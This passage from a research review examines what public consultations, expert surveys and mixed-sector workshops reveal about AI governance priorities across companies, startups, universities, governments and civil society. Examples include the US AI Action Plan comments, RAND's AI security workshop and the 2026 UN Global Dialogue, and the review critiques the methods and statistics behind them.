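The gap may be partly about who can use the results. IBM's voluntary impact assessment and the Leadership Conference's audit could involve similar tests, but if the audit were enforceable, a person whom the system wrongly refused a loan could take its results to a regulator or a court. The Harvard summary describes civil society as a movement for equity and accountability, which doesn't cover all eleven organisations in that group. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, campaigned for federal rules against catastrophic risks.

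This division is older than the Action Plan. In 2023, under President Biden, a federal agency asked how to hold AI systems accountable and received about 1,450 comments. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* counted 52 from corporations, 31 from industry groups, 76 from non-profits, 27 from academic groups and 1,262 from individuals. Corporations and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable standards. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based" regulation, and Imbue was the only one of them to oppose it. As an AI company, Imbue had a stake in the debate it analysed, although it published its data. The split was similar under two very different administrations, which suggests that the pro-industry wording of the 2025 call did not create it.

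An earlier study, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), compared 112 ethics statements and strategies that organisations in 25 countries wrote on their own initiative and published between 2016 and mid-2019. Governments and non-governmental organisations covered a wider range of ethical topics than companies did, engaged more with law and regulation, and involved more people in the drafting. Schiff and colleagues found that shared vocabulary concealed these differences between sectors, as the term "AI safety" does in workshops, although other researchers had seen a global consensus on AI ethics in similar documents.

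### What governments did with the comments

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in the comments and in the finished Action Plan. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on their lives, which appeared less in the plan.

That result is some evidence of whose agenda the plan resembles, but it cannot show that companies' comments shaped the plan. The administration had announced its goals before anyone commented, and companies may have written what they expected it to like. Topics are also a crude measure of agreement, because a comment in favor of stricter regulation and a plan for less of it can both be about regulation.

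IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked instead at specific proposals, comparing the final plan with comments from 755 organisations. The plan included several things many of them had requested, such as AI education, investment in energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It kept NIST's risk framework, which many commenters supported, but ordered the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

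The plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. IAPP lists this among the ideas that departed from the comments' themes, yet the Harvard study identifies federal preemption of state AI laws as one of industry's main demands. The White House was already backing a moratorium in Congress on state AI laws. Because companies and officials wanted much the same thing at the same time, neither analysis can show which group persuaded the other.

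Critics were more certain of the industry's influence. More than 90 campaign groups launched a rival plan and said, in a statement published by the AI Now Institute, that the official one was "written by Big Tech interests". The omissions that IAPP found do fall heavily on critics of the industry. But some of the plan's priorities, such as its campaign against "woke AI", had support from only a few of the organisations that commented, which suggests that the administration also had its own agenda.

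Officials later reconsidered safety standards, apparently for a reason that had little to do with the consultation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in 2026 that the change followed Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government saw a national security risk. In its comment a year earlier, Anthropic had asked for compulsory tests if evidence of such risks appeared.

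Other consultations show how seldom governments explain what they did with the answers. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examines a 2024 request for comments on AI models with openly available weights, issued by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president. The agency asked 52 questions, and most people answered one or two. Aaronson counted 326 distinct comments, 74 percent of them from individuals, a third of whom were anonymous. Most commenters supported open models, often while acknowledging risks. Engine, which represents startups, argued that open models help small firms compete and that rules should depend on how people use AI.

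NTIA's final report in July 2024 also found many benefits in open models, but it barely referred to the comments. Aaronson arranged to interview the staff responsible, but the agency cancelled. Her criticism of the agency's lack of openness is fair, but her broader conclusion that it did not respond to the public is harder to establish, because officials can learn from comments without citing them. Six days before the call for comments closed, the head of NTIA said in a speech that the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open models with the risks that exist without them.

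In a second study, Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this consultation with two others:

| Country | Comments | Largest group | Time allowed | What the government reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NTIA) | 326 | Individuals, 74% | 5 weeks | Almost nothing about what people had said |
| Colombia | 73 | Academics, 58% | 9 days | That comments had improved its plan, without identifying any changes |
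| Australia | 510, of which 447 public | Individuals, 36% | 9 weeks | Which concerns it had heard and which measures answered them |

Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. A ministry official told the researchers that staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the speed makes extensive revision unlikely. Australia's interim response linked its decisions to particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia. One decision was to set up a temporary expert group to help design AI guardrails.

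Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless rate none of the three governments as responsive, because none really changed policy in response to the comments. This seems too harsh on Australia, which created a body that commenters had asked for. Australia was also the only one of the three to combine written comments with substantial live discussion, holding eleven roundtables and a virtual town hall, with about 550 places taken in all. The discussions may have helped officials understand the comments, but Australians also had more time to respond, and the consultation coincided with a report on Robodebt, a scandal over unlawful automated debt collection from welfare recipients. Three cases are too few to tell which of these factors explains Australia's response.

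A better test of influence is to compare a draft published for comment with the final version. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this possible. The draft received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society, and the final report explains how they were used. Even so, a change that matches a comment may not have come from it, because someone in the group that wrote the report may have wanted the same change.

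A government may cite comments carefully without following them, so counting citations cannot establish how much any sector achieved. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their decisions in court. Other research reviewed in the paper finds that businesses do have disproportionate influence over final rules.

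### What a comment leaves out

A consultation lets large developers share some of what only they know about their models. Tran and colleagues examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial submissions to 40 federal consultations on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mainly on websites.

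Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not overwhelm regulators with information through public comments alone. Companies can also use lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Citations miss valuable evidence such as a company's description of its own unpublished test results, and a university may cite only papers that officials have already read.

Comments are also poor evidence of what an organisation would accept. A federal law that replaced state AI laws and required bias audits of systems used for loans and hiring would give Google the uniformity it asked for and the Leadership Conference enforceable audits. Each would also lose something, and their comments do not show whether either would accept such a law, because each listed what it wanted without saying what it would give up in return.

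Commenters have good reasons not to say what they would concede, since a comment is only an opening position and the official who receives it doesn't have to reply. If the Leadership Conference wrote that it could live without state laws, its opponents would treat that as settled and bargain from there. If Google offered to accept compulsory audits, it might get the audits without the uniform law. Companies are also writing for shareholders and rivals, and campaign groups for their members and donors.

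In a meeting, a mediator can propose the whole package at once, or ask each side privately which part it needs most. An official can ask a company whether it would accept a test that its competitors also had to take. Anthropic came close to answering that question unprompted when it offered to accept compulsory testing, but most written comments include no such conditions.

An engineer who concedes a point in a meeting may have no authority to commit their organisation to it, whereas a formal comment usually has the organisation's approval. Organisations often respond to several federal consultations on AI, so a researcher could compare what a company or campaign group wrote before and after its staff attended a workshop.

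## What surveys find about priorities in companies, startups, universities and government

People usually answer surveys anonymously and as individuals, so their employers' lawyers don't have to approve the answers. In principle, surveys can show whether people in different sectors have different priorities themselves or only work for organisations that do. But most of the samples are small, and few researchers have asked people in several sectors the same questions.

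### Safety practices at large developers

The most direct comparison dates from spring 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey to which 51 of the 92 experts invited replied. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

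Almost all respondents agreed with almost every statement, and the average agreement score across all statements was 1.39. 98 percent agreed that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities before release and submit them to third-party audits. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made the statements easier to agree with, just as everyone at a workshop can accept a broad definition of AI safety.

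Lab staff were the keenest, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The paper reports that lab staff differed significantly from both other groups, meaning that chance would rarely produce gaps so large. However, the test compares every member of one group with every member of the other, so its result cannot exceed the number of possible pairs. The paper lists 25 lab staff and 13 academics, which makes 325 pairs, but it reports a result of 325,295. The researchers must have counted each rating as a separate observation, as if one person's 50 answers came from 50 people, which makes the gaps look less likely to be due to chance than they were. If they had counted people, the 0.38 gap between lab staff and academics would have been significant with a standard deviation of 0.4 in individuals' averages, but not with one of 0.6.

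On single statements, no difference between sectors was significant. Some of the gaps were still large:

| What labs should do | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a state body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before deploying it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before deploying it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Let other labs scrutinise them | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
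| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Lab staff also supported pausing development when tests find dangerous capabilities less than everyone else did (1.4 against 1.9). Such gaps are weak evidence that lab staff accept scrutiny from their peers more readily than from the state, because anyone who looks through 50 statements for the largest gaps will find a few that seem to make sense. The lack of significant differences does not show that the sectors agree, either. The researchers rightly set a stricter threshold because they were running so many tests, and with 13 people in a group, only a very large gap could have passed it.

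The lab staff were also unusual because Schuett and colleagues chose experts with a record of work on AI safety and governance. The high average may therefore reflect the views of safety teams better than those of executives or product engineers.

### Expert priorities since 2023

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey* which technical research deserves funding. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each participant rated only the areas they knew, from a list of 105. They rated whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

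Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, followed by testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then testing for deception. The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because it recurs across many areas. For example, the sixteen people who rated work on detecting hidden capabilities scored it above 4 out of 5 on both questions.

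Of the 43 people who described their background, about half were academics and most of the others came from industry or non-profits. Only one worked mainly for a government. The rankings combine all these groups, so they show what technical researchers want but not whether company researchers want something different.

The best evidence of a difference between sectors that clearly exceeds chance comes from Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, which surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms. Even if each group had contained only 100 people, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 39 percent is also notable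 because these experts work in business themselves.

European experts were more sceptical of industry. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements about policy. They invited 203 people, and 29 answered at least one of two rounds in mid-2024: ten from non-profits and think tanks, nine academics, seven policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and three people from industry.

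In the second round, 80 percent of respondents disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on "industry self-regulation through standardization, conformity assessments and code of practices". Only one industry respondent took part in that round. The wording may also have increased disagreement, because someone can value technical standards without wanting companies to regulate themselves. The same respondents rated standards bodies highest among forums for global cooperation on AI, just ahead of international treaties.

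Participants also rated six ways to keep the EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, useful as the technology changes. Funding for enforcement came first, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. Setting standards with industry came fifth, at 3.6, but third, fourth and fifth place were almost tied. If one participant had rated standard-setting one point higher, it would have tied for third.

In the first round, citizen participation came last when respondents ranked five aspects of AI governance, but its average rank of 3.14 was close to the 3 expected if nobody had a preference. In a separate question, respondents rated new arrangements such as citizen panels highly desirable (4.1 out of 5) but not especially likely (2.8). Ojanen and colleagues suggest that people may have ranked participation low because they doubted it was feasible. Some respondents found the ranking questions hard to answer, and the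 researchers dropped that format for the second round.

### Expectations about how fast AI will advance

People who agree about what to do may still disagree about how soon to do it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

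*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, so random variation would account for only about two points of the 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries. But the staff all work for one company, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join it. The staff also have a financial interest in that progress.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. If the main disagreement is about what AI will soon be able to do, a workshop could do more to narrow it by letting officials watch current models at work than by arguing about economics. Such a demonstration would not settle disputes about who should bear the risks, which the survey's headline questions did not cover.

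The public is more worried than experts about AI eliminating jobs. Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults were extremely or very concerned about this, compared with 25 percent of experts. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Experts and the public both worry that government regulation will fall short.

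Workshop participants may also be less cautious than the people their decisions affect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Respondents chose rules that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs, who make up most of those invited to workshops. The same group more strongly preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms.

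### Startups

Surveys of startups are mostly about cost, and many come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) collected views on the draft AI Act from European startups and investors. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, reports that more than 100 startups and 15 venture capital firms took part. At least a third of the startups' systems looked likely to count as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. About half of the startups expected compliance to cost €160,000 to €330,000, which matched the Commission's estimate, and 19 percent expected to pay more.

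Half the startups did not know whether they could afford it, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. About 51 percent expected the law to slow their AI development, and nearly 16 percent expected it to help their business. With around 100 replies, the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower, even if these startups were typical. They were also predicting the effects of a law whose text was not yet final.

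More recent complaints are about costs that founders say they have already paid. *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, published by ITPro, covers a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents had spent over 30 percent of their budgets on compliance. Another 24 percent said they had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. ITPro also cites the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that between 3.3 and 4.3 percent of venture-backed startups had actually moved. The two figures measure different things, since the survey also counts founders who were only considering a move. Considering a move takes no commitment, and founders who want lighter rules have a reason to mention it.

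Trade groups produce the most precise-looking numbers. The App Association, which represents small technology firms, surveyed businesses in the United States, the EU and Britain. It estimates that European and British firms each lose between €94,000 and €322,000 a year because AI models and products launch late. The estimate must involve some guesswork, because no firm can observe what it would have earned from an earlier launch. In the press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, the group's president uses the results to urge American lawmakers to avoid "a culture of compliance".

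Vision Compliance (2026) reported that 78 percent of enterprises were unprepared for the AI Act. The firm sells regulatory advice and based the figure on its own clients. Companies that hire an adviser may be less prepared than others, or better prepared because they take the law more seriously, so the figure for all enterprises could be lower or higher. The firm's clients in banking, energy and manufacturing are also a poor guide to how prepared small startups are.

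These results don't cover what startups do about safety. A founder who complains about an expensive rule may test the product thoroughly or not at all.

### Officials

Government officials' views are even harder to isolate in the data. Schuett and colleagues put government staff in an "other" category with consultants and smaller technology companies, and compared only the remaining groups. Ojanen and colleagues had five policymakers in each round but combined their answers with everybody else's. All but about four people in the second round opposed relying on self-regulation, so at least one of the five policymakers must have opposed it, but we can't tell whether more did.

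The comments in that study are more revealing because an appendix lists each anonymous respondent's sector. One policymaker wanted the EU to concentrate on enforcing the AI Act and helping companies comply. Another thought AI was spreading faster than governments could understand its effects, and wanted quicker decisions without giving up safeguards. An industry respondent called the Act too complex and its definitions too broad. These remarks suggest that some officials and companies might agree on clearer guidance, which would be a good workshop topic. However, comments from two policymakers are not enough to infer the Commission's views.

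### Priorities by sector

In the table below, "well supported" means the finding comes from a survey of hundreds of experts and the difference between sectors is unlikely to be due to chance. "Weakly supported" means the sample was small, self-selected or combined several sectors. "Unknown" means the surveys described here give no usable result.

| Priority or concern | Large developers | Startups | Universities | Government | Civil society |
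|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | High: weakly supported | Unknown | High: weakly supported | Unknown | High: weakly supported |
| Telling the state before deploying a powerful model | Fairly low: weakly supported | Unknown | High: weakly supported | Unknown | Medium: weakly supported |
| Money to enforce existing law | Unknown | Unknown | High: weakly supported | High: weakly supported | High: weakly supported |
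| Lower compliance costs | Unknown | High: weakly supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Doubt that companies will use AI responsibly | 39% of experts in private firms of any size: well supported | Unknown | 60% of experts: well supported | Unknown | Unknown |

An organiser choosing what to ask participants in advance would learn most from the startup and government columns. Even a short questionnaire about testing, sent to 100 founders and 100 officials, would fill in several of the unknowns.

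### Changing jobs, and speaking for an employer

The sectors are also less separate than they look in the columns. Schuett and colleagues let people choose more than one sector, so the same person could count as both an academic and a lab employee. People also move between sectors, as several leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute have done. If a cautious academic joins a company, the average level of caution among company employees rises slightly, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they move to find out whether a new job changes their opinions.

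People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 machine learning researchers in 2019, and 524 replied. Academics were more likely to reply than company researchers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how openly they thought researchers should share their work, but company researchers who disliked openness may have been less likely to reply.

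An employee's opinion can also be far from the employer's policy. In 2023, experts gave an average rating of 1.4 to the idea that labs should have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had either. The experts were also rating what labs should do, not what the law should require, so a lab employee could strongly support outside audits and still agree with a company submission that opposes compulsory ones.

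Staff can sometimes close this gap themselves. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military program for analysing images, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues a year later, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Acting on that answer is much harder than giving it in a survey, but an employer that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists has reason to take even a threat seriously.

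## What happens in the room: records of mixed workshops

Workshop participants have to answer people who disagree with them, unlike people who fill in a survey or write to a consultation, so a good record of a workshop could show whether the exchange changes what anybody wants. Most readouts are too short to show this. RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, published much more about a workshop they ran on AI security, including how they turned the participants' ratings into a ranking.

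### How one workshop ranked 68 ideas

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI security" mainly to mean protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and containing AI agents that might themselves launch attacks. The researchers first invited 30 experts to interviews, and five accepted. The interviews helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects.

Fourteen people then came to the workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They had received the list in advance. They proposed further projects in small groups that mixed the sectors, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. The researchers merged the duplicates, which left 68 projects. Each participant privately rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5 before discussing the reasons with others.

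Seven other experts later estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the groups already working on it. They calculated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its average importance by its average effort, and then by one plus the number of those groups. A project that nobody has started therefore scores twice as high as one of equal importance and effort that a single group is working on.

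An American strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI models had the highest importance score, followed by government sharing of threat intelligence with AI labs, and rules for what AI agents may do in the outside world. The cost-effectiveness ranking was quite different. An open collection of security guidance and training materials came first, although it had the lowest importance score of any project on either top-ten list. Both lists contain much government help for companies, such as public investment in security and background checks for lab staff, but they also include audits, which the companies might not welcome.

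Participants disagreed a lot. Gekker and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating falls from the average. It ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 across the 68 projects and averaged 0.89. If half a group rated a project 3 and the other half rated it 5, the standard deviation would be about 1, so ratings of the typical project were spread almost that widely.

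The researchers did not publish ratings by sector, so readers cannot tell whether officials and companies wanted different things. Confidentiality may be one reason, since the workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule and an average of 5 among the four officials would reveal how each of them had voted. The researchers also report only one round of ratings. A second round after the discussion would have shown whether anybody changed their mind.

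Some of the authors could profit from the results. Three work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own part of it. The company sells red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the paper recommends writing specifications for red-teaming. Another author co-founded a startup that monitors AI agents, and the paper has a chapter on governing them. RAND gave these disclosures to its peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

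The participants supplied the importance ratings, which limits how much the authors could have influenced the ranking. But Irregular's staff helped design the workshop, and the research team wrote the first list and merged the ideas. Of the twenty projects whose scores appear in the paper, participants disagreed most about the red-teaming specifications.

### How the scoring rule affected the ranking

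Before averaging the ratings of 1 to 5, Gekker and colleagues converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the participants' scoring guide described each rating. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4 and a hundred times as much as a 3.

Suppose four officials rate a project 5 and the ten other participants rate it 3. Its converted average is (4 × 100 + 10 × 1)/14, or about 29. If all fourteen people rate another project 4, its converted average is 10. The officials' favourite wins, although on the original scale it would have lost with an average of 3.6 against 4.

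Something similar happened at the workshop. Participants could skip projects, and the published averages and spreads contain enough information to work out how many people gave each rating to the top four:

| Project | Ratings of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Converted average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with labs | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
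| Rules for what AI agents may do | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |

Confidential computing is hardware that protects a model and its data while the model is running. Everyone who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5. It would have ranked first on ordinary averages, and the deterrence strategy would have ranked no higher than seventh. Only nine of the fourteen participants rated the deterrence strategy, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to seventh even under the researchers' own rule.

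The conversion is defensible for a funder, because a few projects may matter far more than the rest, and an ordinary average would rank them below projects that everybody finds fairly useful. It suits a mixed workshop less well if the aim is to find proposals that every sector can accept. With fourteen people voting, one participant who raises a rating from 4 to 5 adds more than six points to the average, while one who lowers a rating from 2 to 1 subtracts less than one. A keen minority can therefore give a project a high rank despite other people's objections. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. Printing both rankings side by side would have let readers see how much it did.

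### Technical experts in San Francisco and Singapore

Among these meetings, the Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco in November 2024, is the only other single-room workshop with a full list of names and employers. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* names 51 people. Three held government posts. Four worked for Nvidia, Google DeepMind or Meta, none for OpenAI or Anthropic, and seven for younger AI companies such as Cohere, Mistral and Credo AI.

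Participants agreed that no model is safe for every use and that developers need better ways to compare safety tools. They also agreed that openness can make AI safer. This is less surprising because, as François and colleagues explain, the series of meetings began alongside a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison".

Mozilla's readout says in a single sentence, without an example, that startups and larger firms often approach safety differently because they face different risks and have different resources, but that both need good monitoring tools. François and colleagues partly explain the difference when they write that, where regulation is unsettled, companies often adopt safety measures to protect their reputation. A well-known company has more reputation to lose than a little-known startup. Participants also complained that safety tools are expensive to run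 and that expertise is scarce, and both problems are worse for a small firm.

Harms from military AI also came up, but the readout attributes that discussion to "some participants" and doesn't describe the other side. The French government co-sponsored the meeting, and its minister for AI gave the closing remarks. The organisers therefore had a direct route to the people planning the French summit three months later, which makes their claim to have informed it more plausible. But the government may equally have sponsored the event because it already liked the message.

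Two weeks later, Concordia AI held its closed workshop in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, a local body that promotes AI testing. According to Concordia AI, participants thought that formal testing standards might be premature and that it would be better to let different approaches develop first. Participants in San Francisco had asked for standardised evaluations. Each readout presents its view as broadly shared, so an official who read only one would be misled about what experts think.

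The Singapore group agreed that companies should set thresholds at which extra safeguards apply. It also warned that regulators who punish companies too harshly for reporting incidents will hear about fewer of them. The group could not settle whether to remove general biological knowledge from models, which might hinder useful research as well as weapons development. One suggestion was to give models that keep this knowledge only to vetted users. The readout does not identify the participants' sectors, which matters because the warning about incident reports would be more persuasive from a regulator than from a company that expects to file them. The readout also announces no follow-up.

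A much larger conference in Singapore in April 2025 produced a longer document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, alongside officials from Singapore, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. Eight academics prepared a draft, and participants commented on it over several rounds.

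Rival companies and rival countries could agree on this text partly because it covers technical research and excludes policy, so nobody had to decide who must do the research or what should happen to a company that ignores it. The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors gain by sharing, and gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on aviation safety information. In AI, carefully defined risk thresholds are one such area. Contributors took part as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything. The document does not record what they disagreed about. A second edition followed in 2026.

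### Arguments about policy at the Ashby Workshops

Fathom's meetings in Virginia dealt with the policy questions that the Singapore drafters avoided. The first, in January 2025, brought together 180 people from government, business, academia and civil society. According to Fathom, they agreed most strongly that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs education about it. Many feared that too much regulation would stifle innovation, yet "many if not most" wanted advance guardrails and testing requirements for the most extreme risks. An official would want to know whether this was a majority, and how many supporters worked for companies that would have to run the tests.

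The readout records some disagreements. Guests agreed that AI talent was scarce but were divided over whether to prioritize attracting skilled immigrants or training Americans. They also disagreed over whether the government should direct private companies as it has during national crises. On energy, they wanted faster permits but were unsure whether to start with the states or the federal government.

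More than 150 people attended the second meeting, according to Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026). The meeting's sharpest recorded disagreement was between former White House officials. One thought that continued progress in AI justified measures such as export controls, while another wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could develop in several ways. Security specialists from three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed that they struggle to explain to policymakers how fast AI is changing. On those two panels, people's sector was a poor guide to who would agree with whom.

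Another session simulated negotiations between the United States and China. Fathom reports that players found they could not negotiate abroad until they had agreed on a position at home. Officials may remember this better after failing at the task than after reading about it, though people could have worked it out without a simulation.

Fathom followed up with a briefing for Congress in May. Its *Congressional Briefing* reports that companies using AI in health care, retail and media spoke directly with policymakers, and that they agreed on the need for clear standards and outside checks. Fathom had already recommended independent verification bodies after the 2026 workshops, so it has a proposal to promote, though it takes no money from companies and has no obvious commercial interest in the idea.

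### Geneva in July 2026

More than 3,000 people took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries.

Its main product was a summary by the two diplomats who chaired it, which came out in September. The UN lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

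- AI could bring large benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and help.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

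None of the four areas commits anyone to do anything. They also follow governments' priorities more closely than those of other groups. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building appears in two of the four areas, and none mentions testing advanced models. Most UN members are developing countries, so the split between governments and other groups may have as much to do with wealth as with sector.

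The format left little room for argument. The UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session on safety, shows the moderator limiting panellists to three minutes each and cutting several off. Speakers from the floor alternated between states and other organisations, and their microphones switched off when their time ran out.

A useful disagreement came up in Geneva. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that officials comparing the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with a South-East Asian framework had found far more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, then said his firm had tried and failed to use an AI model to match up different countries' rules. "Transparency" in an international standard meant that a company must be able to explain its model, he said, whereas in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence.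 Rules that look alike to officials can therefore require different work from engineers. The moderator moved on to the next question, but a workshop could have spent an afternoon going through the rules one by one.

Five civil society coalitions complained in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and others had few opportunities to engage directly. The coalitions wanted the official summary to call for bans or moratoriums on AI uses such as biometric mass surveillance, but the four areas of convergence, which include human rights, contain no bans.

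People disagreed about the meeting's value. At a dialogue that Brookings helped to run later that month, several people were optimistic, and more than one thought the meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms discussed, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They are right that the UN lacks this authority, but even with it, a first meeting of this size could hardly have produced binding rules.

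On 8 July, 180 people stayed for a smaller meeting on human rights and AI. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) lists 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. Participants concluded that international forums had created places to talk but had not shown how people's contributions affect the results. Fewer than one in ten participants came from industry, so their conclusion is mainly evidence of what campaigners think, although the UN consultation's own results give it some support.

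The UN human rights office also ran a session there for large technology companies and Asian startups. In surveys, startups mostly complain about the cost of rules, but participants here also discussed startups' dependence on large companies for models, computing power, data and access to customers. They encouraged large companies to share safety tools and testing resources, and governments to pay for technical help. A startup might hesitate to criticise a company whose model its product runs on, particularly with that company's staff present, so the friendly tone of these recommendations is not strong evidence of good relations.

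The human rights office and its partner plan a practical guide for AI product teams in early 2027, and the UN will hold its second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister ask the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks before that meeting. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups. Its *Responsible AI takes shape* (2026) announces a public tracker on which organisations can report what they have done, and an independent annual assessment of the results. If companies report only their successes, the assessment will be more useful than the tracker.

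### Invitations, secrets and travel

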